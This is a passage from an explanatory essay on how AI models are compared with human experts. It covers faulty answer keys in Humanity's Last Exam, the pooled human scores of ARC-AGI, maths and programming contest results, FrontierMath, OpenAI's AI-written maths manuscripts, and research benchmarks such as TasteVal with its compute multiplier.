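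The models' low scores are also partly by design, as Phan and colleagues acknowledge. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A short-answer question qualified only if all of the models failed, and a multiple-choice question only if no more than one succeeded. Two of these models, GPT-4o and o1, later scored 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam. Phan and colleagues say the scores weren't zero mainly because a model may answer the same question differently on another try.

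Even so, Humanity's Last Exam describes a significant gap between models and "the expert human frontier". In a Texas A&M (2026) article, Nguyen, who worked on the project, called the gap between AI and human intelligence wide and the exam one of the clearest assessments of it. He may be right that the gap was wide, but the exam had measured only the models' performance, not that of human experts.

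### When the answer key is wrong

An expert can also lose marks for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong. Phan and colleagues told their reviewers that they did not have to verify a question's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. With questions this specialised, wrong answers could easily have passed review.

The filter made matters worse, because models are almost always marked wrong on a question with a wrong answer key, even if they work out the true answer. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to stump the models, and about 13,000 questions got through. If 5% of the 70,000 had wrong keys and nearly all of those got through, they would make up about 27% of the 13,000. This is only an illustration, since some attempts were probably retries and human reviewers later removed many questions, but it shows how a low error rate among submissions can become a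 high one among the questions that pass the filter.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used its own agent and independent experts to check the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. It attributes the errors to the filter. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

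In their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, Phan and colleagues found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% when one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. They defend using several reviewers because one sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter but that the others had missed. Some answers also come from contributors' own experiments, so a search of the literature may contradict a correct answer. These are fair points against the 30% figure, but an error rate of 18% would still be large enough to distort a comparison between a model and an expert.

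Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) later audited the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They had outside experts check every question, compared the official answers with eight attempts by each of several models, and left the final decision to their own experts. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged. For another 1,143, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, and a third group chose or combined them. The remaining 689 are still uncertain, often because the question depends on a convention or on specialist knowledge that the auditors lacked.

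One faulty question was about speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model in which a cheaper draft model proposes words and the main model accepts or rejects them. The question asked how often the main model should accept if the two models are identical. According to the key, the rate was below 1, because different chip routines produce slightly different numbers. The rule for accepting a word t, however, is

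min(1, P_main(t) / P_draft(t))

which equals exactly 1 when the two probabilities are the same. An engineer who had watched such a system run might still defend the original answer.

Some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the worked solution, so they don't affect scores. The models' results suggest that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the wording or the answer, in the auditors' judgment. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the text-only questions rose from 40.4% to 48.2% after the repairs, a gain of 7.8 points. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, it rose from 19.0% to 48.9%, a gain of 29.9 points. If its score on the other questions did not change, the changed questions make up about 7.8 / 29.9, or 26%, of the text-only questions. The same calculation for GPT-5.2 gives the same share.

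Models helped find the suspect questions and check the repairs, so the new answer keys may favour answers that models tend to give. Zhai and colleagues also work at Alibaba, which develops some of the models they tested. But their estimate is in line with FutureHouse's, and it makes the 90% claim even harder to believe. If just half of the changed questions had a wrong answer in the original key, an expert who made no mistakes would have scored about 87%.

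### ARC-AGI: who solves 100%?

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that need no specialist knowledge. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI's promoters have often said that humans can solve all of the puzzles.

People have solved 100% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 because the organisers kept a puzzle only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. About nine or ten people tried each one, according to notes in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. The average tester scored 60%. The "baseline" in that post's title must be this average, since no score can surpass 100%.

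The two figures fit together easily. If nine people try a puzzle and each has a 60% chance of solving it, the probability that at least two succeed is

1 − 0.4⁹ − 9 × 0.6 × 0.4⁸ = 0.996

so almost every such puzzle would qualify. Even a puzzle that only one person in five can solve has a 56% chance of getting in. A tester can therefore fail four puzzles in ten on a test that "humans" solve completely.

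The first version shows a similar gap without such a selection rule. A separate study recruited 1,729 crowd workers, who averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. With ten workers on each evaluation puzzle, at least one solved it 99% of the time. The human score for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is also pooled.

The 100% figure is good evidence that people can solve every puzzle, which matters if models fail puzzles that look easy. The 60% figure is the relevant one for the claim that a model is worse than a person. A comparison with elite performers would need the score of the best individual tester, and neither figure is that score.

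### A review of 115 human baselines

Human scores on other tests have similarly mixed origins. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected such scores to put people and models on one scale, and its list includes the following.

| Test | Human score | What the score is |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 90% | One three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| MATH | 40% | One PhD student in computer science |
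| PRBench Finance | 79.6% | The rate at which experts agreed with one another |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 95.6% | A majority vote of five crowd workers |
| SimpleBench (trick questions) | 83.7% | Nine people without special training |
| VPCT | 100% | Three volunteers |

*Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) recommends how to design, run and report a human baseline. The recommendations draw on measurement theory and on how psychology, economics and political science compare groups of people. The paper condenses them into a checklist and applies it to 115 published baselines.

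Wei and colleagues concluded that most of the comparisons "aren't very trustworthy". They singled out studies that tested too few people and studies that in effect gave people and models different tasks.

The table's percentages look more precise than they are when only a few experts took the test. Suppose again that experts' scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points. With three experts, the 95% confidence interval extends about 25 points either side of their average. With ten experts it extends about 7 points, and with a hundred about 2. A model that scores 8 points above the average of three experts may well be below the average of experts in general. The two MATH scores are an extreme case, because each group had only one person and their scores differ by 50 points.

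Mismatched tasks can be hard to spot because the name of the test stays the same. The Policy Lab's list pairs both MATH scores with "MATH level 5", the hardest part of that test, but the two people answered questions from all levels. They would presumably have done worse on level 5 alone, so the pairing probably overstates their ability at that level. Using GPQA's 65% as a baseline for Diamond is the same mistake, but it understates expert performance, because experts do better on Diamond than on the wider set.

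Evaluators often report uncertainty only for the model's score. The UK AI Security Institute gives a standard error for each model's GPQA result, such as 3.4 points for GPT-5.1, but none for the experts' 69.7%. Intervals around both scores would show that GPT-5.1's 65.2% is too close to the experts' score to tell which is higher.

The Policy Lab, which cites the checklist with approval, has these problems in its own data. Most of its groups of humans have only two to four scores each, and the studies behind the scores differ in time limits, pay and access to tools. When it included everyday common-sense tests, average people appeared more capable than domain experts, mainly because researchers had given the common-sense tests mostly to average people and the hard science tests mostly to experts.

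### The cost of asking experts

The best objection to such a checklist is that experts are expensive and, in some fields, hard to find. A full baseline for Humanity's Last Exam would need specialists in more than a hundred subjects. If three experts each spent an hour on a question, the 2,500 questions would take 7,500 hours. At an assumed but reasonable rate of $100 an hour, this would cost $750,000, more than the prize pool for writing the questions. For the more obscure questions, the only people qualified to answer might be the question's author and a few colleagues who have already discussed the problem with the author.

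This is a good argument against testing experts on every question, but a weak one against testing them on a sample. Having three experts answer each of 300 questions would cost $90,000 at the same rate. If they averaged 80%, the error from sampling the questions would be about 4.5 points either way, small enough to tell whether 90% is plausible. Humanity's Last Exam had already found reviewers for two samples of that size. Asking some of them to answer the questions before seeing the answer key would have given at least a rough baseline.

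When developers cannot obtain even a sample, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lets them omit a human baseline if they explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible. It asks them to provide another point of reference, such as the scores of earlier models. If they rely on experts' judgments of what a good score would be, they should say how they obtained those judgments. Labelling the 90% claim as an estimate would have prevented much of the confusion over it.

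Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests getting the human standard from places where people already judge each other's work, such as academic journals or short-story competitions. A model could submit an entry, and the judges would hold it to the same standard as everyone else. Epoch acknowledges that the newer kinds of test take more time and money to create than a set of exam questions, but also describes a much cheaper one. Its staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit, labelled them, and asked models to find the step in the manual that first uses each part. The best models scored about 40%. Epoch says it has no strong human baseline for the task, though some light experiments suggest that people can do it in well under half an hour.

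## Mathematics and programming: contests and open problems

Contests are a cheaper way to get an expert score because strong competitors enter them anyway and want to win, and the organisers publish the marks. The problems are new each year, so they cannot have been in a model's training data. A developer only has to give its model the same problems.

### The International Mathematical Olympiad

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) must be under 20. They write full proofs for six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Each problem is worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

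In 2024 a Google system took two to three days to solve four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*. A year later Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35, from five complete solutions. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) notes that this was the gold-medal threshold. Dawn reported that about 10% of the human contestants won gold that year and five had full marks, so the two systems scored in roughly the top tenth of the field but below the best five.

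The two scores of 35 were verified differently. Only Google had officially entered, as Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) explains, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed its result. OpenAI tested its model separately. It said it had followed the contestants' rules, with the same two sessions and no tools or internet, according to The Independent. Three IMO medallists from outside the company graded the proofs, Gulf Daily News reported.

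Even the confirmation Google received covered only its proofs. According to The Sizzle, Dolinar said the IMO could not check how much computing a company had used, whether a person had helped, or whether the result could be reproduced. The marking also seems to have been looser than it is for contestants. Coordinators, the officials who settle the marks, normally work from confidential marking schemes, hear from team leaders and confer with one another to keep their marks consistent. In *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, one of them recalls company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate proofs on the spot. *IMO 2025* (2025), a participant's account, calls claims of "officially graded" solutions misrepresentations at best. These complaints are about procedure, though, and Dolinar said the graders had found Google's proofs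 clear and mostly easy to follow.

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), announced perfect scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The human field in Shanghai was the largest yet, with 666 contestants from 117 teams, according to MAA's *Team USA takes second place at 67th IMO* (2026), and seven contestants had full marks. Xiaohongshu says that companies received the problems only after the contestants had finished and had to submit by a deadline without human help, and that the organisers graded the results. These conditions are closer to a controlled test than anything in 2025, although the description comes from one of the entrants.

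| Year | System | Points | Who graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Google DeepMind | 35 | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI | 35 | Three outside medallists |
| 2026 | Huawei | 42 | IMO organisers, by the companies' account |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu | 42 | IMO organisers, by the companies' account |
| 2026 | Four models that an investor tested | 42 each | AI agents based on Claude |

The investor in the last row, Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures, tried models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Jurnalul points out that much of the press treated all six perfect scores as equivalent. Das's scores are the weakest evidence, since one of the four entries came from Anthropic, which also makes Claude.

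Xiaohongshu's score also came from a model working inside a scaffold. *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* (DataNorth, 2026) describes the entry as an internal scaffold around a branch of dots-note-3.0. The scaffold generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credits the score to dots-note-3.0 itself, which the company planned to release openly, but someone who downloads the model alone should not expect 42 points.

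The exam also cannot measure ability beyond a perfect score. A system with 42 points has tied with seven teenagers, and its score does not show whether it is slightly or vastly better than they are. The contestants are elite for their age, but most have not yet started a degree in mathematics.

### Programming problems with exact answers

Programming contests avoid most arguments over grading because a computer checks whether each submitted program passes the organisers' hidden tests.

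At the 2025 final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in Baku, 139 university teams from a field of about 3,000 universities had five hours to solve twelve problems. The winning university team, from St Petersburg, solved 11, Google's system solved 10, and OpenAI's solved all 12, according to the Korean journalist 안 in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*. Both AI systems solved problem C, which no university team did. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 11 problems for OpenAI and an experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission, so GPT-5 alone would have matched the winning university team's count.

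The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. OpenAI's system scored at the 49th percentile in 2024 and outscored all but five of the 330 human contestants in 2025. In 2026, a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 out of 600, against 498.27 for the best human and a gold-medal threshold of 361.12. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that the system ran during the contest under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. Ginsburg believes this is the first time an AI system has outscored the top human on an IOI problem set.

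The same paper indicates how much of such a score comes from elicitation. On the 2025 problems, a smaller model initially scored 130 points. Further training on contest problems raised its score to 291. A procedure that repeatedly writes, evaluates and refines programs then added 177 points without changing the model, bringing the score to 468, above that year's gold threshold of 438.3.

Exact answers make repetition pay. If a system has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it will solve the problem within ten attempts with probability

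1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

and within fifty with probability 0.995. Real attempts are less independent than this, since a model that has misread a problem may well misread it again. But when a wrong program costs little and a right one is easy to recognise, a fast machine can afford a lot of failures.

The algorithm division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals probably has the strongest human field for this kind of problem. AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, invites twelve of the world's best programmers to compete in it. In 2025 OpenAI's models weren't good enough to take part, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). In 2026 an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the seven-hour final and scored 8,300 points. The runner-up scored 4,300, and no human solved problems C or E.

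The system needed about three hours for problem D, and it solved E after nearly six hours and five wrong submissions. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said that in trials on earlier contests it had typically finished everything in under an hour. He described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small scaffold and no internet access, and said that OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

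### Long optimisation

AtCoder's heuristic division sets a single problem for which nobody knows the best possible answer. Any working program gets a score, and competitors spend the whole contest trying to raise theirs.

People stayed ahead of AI for longer in heuristic programming contests. At the 2025 AtCoder Heuristics World Finals in Tokyo, competitors had ten hours to work out how to send robots across a grid to their destinations with as few commands as possible. They could add walls before the robots started and sort the robots into groups that moved together. An OpenAI model competed against the twelve human finalists without help and under the same rules, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. It led for most of the day before Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, overtook it. He won with about 1.81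 trillion points to the model's 1.65 trillion, a lead of 9.5% by the figures in Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions*. AtCoder had picked the other eleven finalists from its top-ranked players, according to Tom's Hardware's *Polish programmer beats OpenAI's custom AI in 10-hour marathon*, and all of them finished behind the model.

Dębiak won with a simple design. According to 홍 (2026), in *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'*, he judged that nobody could design the groups, routes and walls all together in ten hours. So he put the robots into one group, sent it along a fixed route, and let his program improve only the placement of the walls. At the end, robots that had missed their destinations moved individually. A simple design is quick to test and wastes less time if it turns out to be wrong.

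Extra attempts help less on a problem like this than on one with an exact answer. If the scores of separate attempts were normally distributed, going from ten attempts to a hundred would raise the expected best score by only about one standard deviation, just as it does when a researcher tests more experts. A larger gain requires a better approach, and in 2025 the best human still had an edge in choosing one. Dębiak warned against drawing firm conclusions from one contest, and counted the model's ability to try many changes at once among its strengths.

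In December 2025, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI beat 804 people to win a four-hour contest, one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests. The agent spent about $1,300 on calls to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its program valued machines that were not yet running as if they already were, an idea the problem setters had not foreseen. However, this one win is weak evidence of the agent's usual level. CNews's *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) adds that the agent had placed between 8th and 53rd in earlier contests and that it ranked only 66th among active users by rating.

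The results of the 2026 World Tour Finals are harder to attribute to luck. For the two-day heuristic final, the organisers chose a problem meant to favour humans. Competitors arranged mirrors, beam splitters and absorbing blocks on a 20×20 grid to produce 100 different brightness levels, with at most 200 changes to the layout. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) sets out the rules, which required at least five minutes between submissions and offered an extra 600,000 yen to anyone who finished first and beat the AI. A human led briefly on the second day, but nobody won the bonus, and OpenAI's agent finished close to the maximum of 50 billion points, with about seven times the best human score.

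The scale of the scores depends on how the organisers wrote the scoring formula, so a sevenfold lead in points does not imply a sevenfold lead in skill, and the 9.5% margin of 2025 is not comparable with the sevenfold margin of 2026. Dębiak offered a more useful measure, the extra time people would need to match the agent's score. He guessed at least a few more days, though he stressed how uncertain this was. OpenAI sponsored the 2026 finals, as it had in 2025. This could hardly have affected the algorithm results, which depended on whether programs passed the tests. If the organisers' choice of heuristic problem had any effect, it worked against OpenAI.

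### FrontierMath and its human contest

Contest problems are short by the standards of research. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, created FrontierMath to get closer to what professional mathematicians do. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced it as a set of hundreds of original problems that take experts hours or days. Most are private, and a computer can check the answers.

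Epoch then held a contest at MIT to get a human score. About forty people competed in eight teams of four or five, and each team had four and a half hours to work on 23 problems. They could search the web and write code but could not use generative AI. Seven were general problems that a strong undergraduate could attempt, and the other sixteen were advanced problems in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. The top three teams won prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400, and the other participants received $150 each.

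Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the human teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19% (between four and five problems). OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the best models on FrontierMath at the time, solved 22% (five problems). Together the teams solved 35% (eight problems), counting every problem that at least one team solved. Epoch considers the model and the average team roughly level.

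The 35% figure flatters the participants in one respect, since it gives them eight tries at each problem against the model's one. Epoch had also chosen problems to suit the people who were coming. In other respects it is a weak stand-in for what mathematicians can do:

- A team of five had 22.5 hours of working time between them, or just under one person-hour per problem. All sixteen advanced problems came from FrontierMath's research-level tier, and Epoch says that even a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours.
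- Most teams were about half undergraduates.
- No team had a specialist in all four advanced subjects.

A specialist with several weeks, a library and colleagues to ask would surely solve more of the problems in their own field than these teams did, but nobody has measured how many more. The 35% came from mixed teams working for one long afternoon. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, whose collection of human baselines supplied several of the exam scores above, lists it under "Committee of Domain Experts", which readers would take to mean something closer to a panel of professors.

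Epoch tried to estimate a human score for the whole of FrontierMath by reweighting the contest results to match the benchmark's mix of difficulties. That raised the team average to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. The same adjustment would give o4-mini 37%, but it had scored only 19% on the full set. This may be because the easier problems in the contest were unusually easy for their tier. Epoch settled on 30–50% as the most informative range for the human score, but acknowledged that this estimate was ambiguous.

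The contest did not include Tier 4, a later and harder set of research-level problems, so the human scores do not apply to it. In July 2025 the best model scored 6.3% on Tier 4, according to *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025). Other reports put the best score at launch at about 5%. Epoch was scoring models on 48 problems, so 6.3% means three solved, and the two figures differ by less than one problem. Later in 2025 GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in one run (13%) and eight over two runs.

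QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% by September 2026. The model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

In the meantime, a June 2026 update had addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The corrected Tier 4 has 43 problems. A score of 97.6% matches 40 correct answers out of 41, so Epoch probably still leaves out two public sample problems.

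The corrections can explain only a small part of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 answers were wrong, and a model always lost the mark on those problems even when its mathematics was right, a measured score of 6.3% would correspond to a true score of 6.3 / 0.58, or about 11%. This overstates the effect of the corrections, because some errors were surely in the wording or too minor to matter.

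Another doubt arises because OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* discloses. A model that had memorised all 28 and failed the rest would have scored 58%. Unless the corrected set is split very differently, Astra must have solved nearly all of the problems that Epoch withheld from OpenAI.

It seems safe to say that the best model can now solve problems that would take a specialist hours or days, in almost any branch of mathematics. No single mathematician could do that, if only because nobody knows all the branches. It is unknown whether a group of specialists with enough time would also reach 97.6%. Epoch cautions that FrontierMath problems, whose answers their authors already knew, do not directly represent research.

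### Problems without a human score

Open problems have no answer key, and people score zero on any set of them because the set includes only problems that no human has solved. Humanity's Last Exam had the opposite bias, since its contributors kept only questions that models had failed. A model that solves an open problem is the first to do so, but it may have outperformed very few people if hardly anyone had tried.

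A problem listed as open may already have been solved. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of questions, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. This was useful work, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought at the time that such literature searches were AI's most immediate use in mathematics.

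Testing AI systems on a fixed list of problems guards against reporting only their successes. Epoch AI ran such a test on 68 Erdős problems, and AI systems solved two (3%) within a fixed budget and five (7%) across all attempts.

In September 2026, OpenAI said it had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and carries a $1 million prize. An unreleased model worked on it for about 88 hours, followed by 17 hours of formalisation and verification, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

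The claim is disputed, partly over whose work it was. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, mathematicians who had been working on the problem, allege that OpenAI accessed their data, used their ideas and then spent about $15 million on computing. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies the allegations. Whose work it was matters for any comparison with humans, because a system that completes other people's argument has done less than one that starts from nothing. The cost also matters, since the alleged $15 million would pay a hundred mathematicians $150,000 each for a year.

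On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, sorted into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each family corresponds to one problem, the success rate is about 9%, not accounting for errors in the manuscripts. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

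The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and an answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras. Another manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis requires that there be none above 1/2, so this would be a startling partial result if it holds.

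### How much of the release has been checked

Many of the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each logical step. This almost rules out a gap in the reasoning. It does not show that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, so a person still has to read the definitions and assumptions.

About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts had a Lean proof by late November 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and accepts that results without a formal proof may contain mistakes. It consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings.

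Errors surfaced within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It revised 14 more. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, which is better treated as a minimum error rate, since nobody could have read all 722 papers in a day.

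Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. That list would show which kinds of problem the model tends to fail on, which a success rate alone cannot show.

### Choosing problems and building theory

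Even if every proof is correct, many mathematicians would deny that the model has matched the best of them. Their work also includes deciding which questions are worth answering and developing ideas that others can use. A proof of an old conjecture is often valuable mainly for the new techniques it required or for a connection it reveals between two fields.

On this view, a proof nobody can follow is worth much less than its theorem suggests. Melissa Lee of Monash University says a senior colleague could not understand the paper that solved one of his favourite problems. He said he would have binned it as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile had a better impression of the papers he looked at, which cited other authors more fully.

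The complaint about writing may not last. OpenAI promises better explanations and citations in future releases and plans workshops where researchers can study the results. Mathematicians have also often needed years to turn the first proof of a theorem, even a human-written one, into one they can teach. If the proofs are correct, some of the understanding may come later. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the day of the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes result.

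The argument about choosing problems is harder to settle. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they suspected that the model had posed some of the problems itself, because the questions seemed too specific, or too contrary to what experts believed, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model already does some of the choosing, though posing a question it can answer is easier than finding one that a field will work on for decades.

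No one has yet scored both mathematicians and AI models on how well they propose problems. One test could ask leading mathematicians and a model to propose problems, have other experts rate them blind, and check ten years later which ones had led to further results. A test of theory-building would take at least as long.

Mathematicians who work without AI may also become difficult to find for such a test. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

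## AI research: experts and models on the same budget

Some AI research can be scored, like a programming contest. Someone trying to make a model train faster or answer more accurately can measure each attempt and keep the best one. Other parts of research, such as choosing a question and deciding when the evidence has answered it, have no score. Comparisons between models and experts have mostly covered the scored work, where testers can give both sides the same problem, computer and number of hours.

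In 2024, METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, ran an early comparison of human experts and AI agents called RE-Bench. Both worked on the same seven problems in machine-learning engineering, and a program scored their solutions. The agents did better when both sides had two hours per problem, and the experts did better when both had longer. Those agents are now obsolete, so the result is a poor guide to how agents and experts compare today. But it shows that whether agents beat experts can depend on the time limit, even with the same people, problems and models.

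### Why the time limit can decide the winner

An agent reads a large program in seconds and can have a working first attempt within minutes. A human expert may spend the first hour finding out what the code does, but then learns from each failed experiment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent scores 40 points after one hour and gains 5 each time the time budget doubles, while the expert scores 10 after one hour and gains 15 with each doubling.

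| Hours allowed | Agent | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45 | 25 |
| 8 | 55 | 55 |
| 32 | 65 | 85 |

If an agent leads an expert by 30 points after one hour, and each doubling of the time adds 5 points to the agent's score and 15 to the expert's, the expert catches up when 10 log₂ t = 30, where t is the time in hours. This happens at eight hours. If a better agent gained 10 points per doubling, the expert would need 64 hours to catch up. A modest improvement in how well agents use their time can therefore push the crossing beyond the length of any test that experts are willing to sit.

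Agents have often wasted long time budgets. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 17 models 36 tasks, such as speeding up a sorting program, with limits of 2 to 12 hours. A model's persistence in measuring, editing and trying again predicted its score better than the quality of its first attempt did. Many models stopped early, and others ran out of time without producing a valid solution.

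A time limit on a model also measures how long it takes over each step, which is unrelated to skill. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models for three hours on tasks such as repairing a broken scientific analysis. Because 42% of the successes came after the first hour, a one-hour limit would have moved Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 from fourth place to ninth. hy4 needed fewer steps per success than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two best models in the test. It was slow because each step took 141 seconds, compared with 23 for the fastest model.

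### How TasteVal works

*TasteVal*, the October 2026 benchmark with the 24 experts described earlier, mainly limits computing rather than time. It measures experimental taste, the skill of deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. It has eight tasks, and each attempt goes as follows.

1. The researcher, who is either a person or the model under test, studies the task and describes an experiment in words.
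2. A separate coding agent writes and runs the code on one H100, a chip used for training AI models. This agent is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody tells it whether it is working for a person or a model.
3. The coding agent reports the results, including a score on one set of data. It also records a score on a second, hidden set, which the researcher never sees.
4. The researcher designs the next experiment. This continues until the chip has been busy for 40 hours or 120 hours have passed on the clock.

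The researcher picks one submission, and its score on the hidden data is the final result. Because both sides use the same coding agent, a difference in results should mostly reflect their choice of experiments. Thinking does not count toward the 40 hours. The experts worked for a median of 67 hours, while the median model run took 48 hours of wall-clock time.

The benchmark's tasks are secret, but its creators published one they had decided not to use. It asks the researcher to choose 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, including plenty of spam and cookie notices. A small model then trains on the selection and is scored on how well it predicts clean text in the nine languages, weighted equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. The researcher has to work out how often to repeat the scarce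 text and how strictly to filter the rest, and 40 hours are not enough to try every combination.

### The compute multiplier

The main result is a compute multiplier, which compares how much computing the two sides need to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = C_expert(s) / C_model(s)

Here s is the lower of the two final scores, and C(s) is the number of GPU hours (hours of chip use) each side needed to reach it. In the paper's example, the expert uses the full 40 hours to reach a final score, and the model passes that score after 20. The multiplier is 40/20 = 2, so the model needed half as much computing.

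When the model finishes below the experts, the same formula gives a multiplier below 1. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, has a multiplier of 0.07, which means the experts would have needed about 7% of its budget, or just under three hours, to match its final result.

Each model made six attempts at each task. The overall multiplier is a geometric mean, so multipliers of 4 on one task and ¼ on another average out to 1. A direct comparison with experts doesn't measure how much further a model's score rises after it passes their best score, so the creators compare the newest models with an older one, Opus 5.0, and convert the result into expert units.

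The table also gives each model's final score, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert attempt scores 1. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
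| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |

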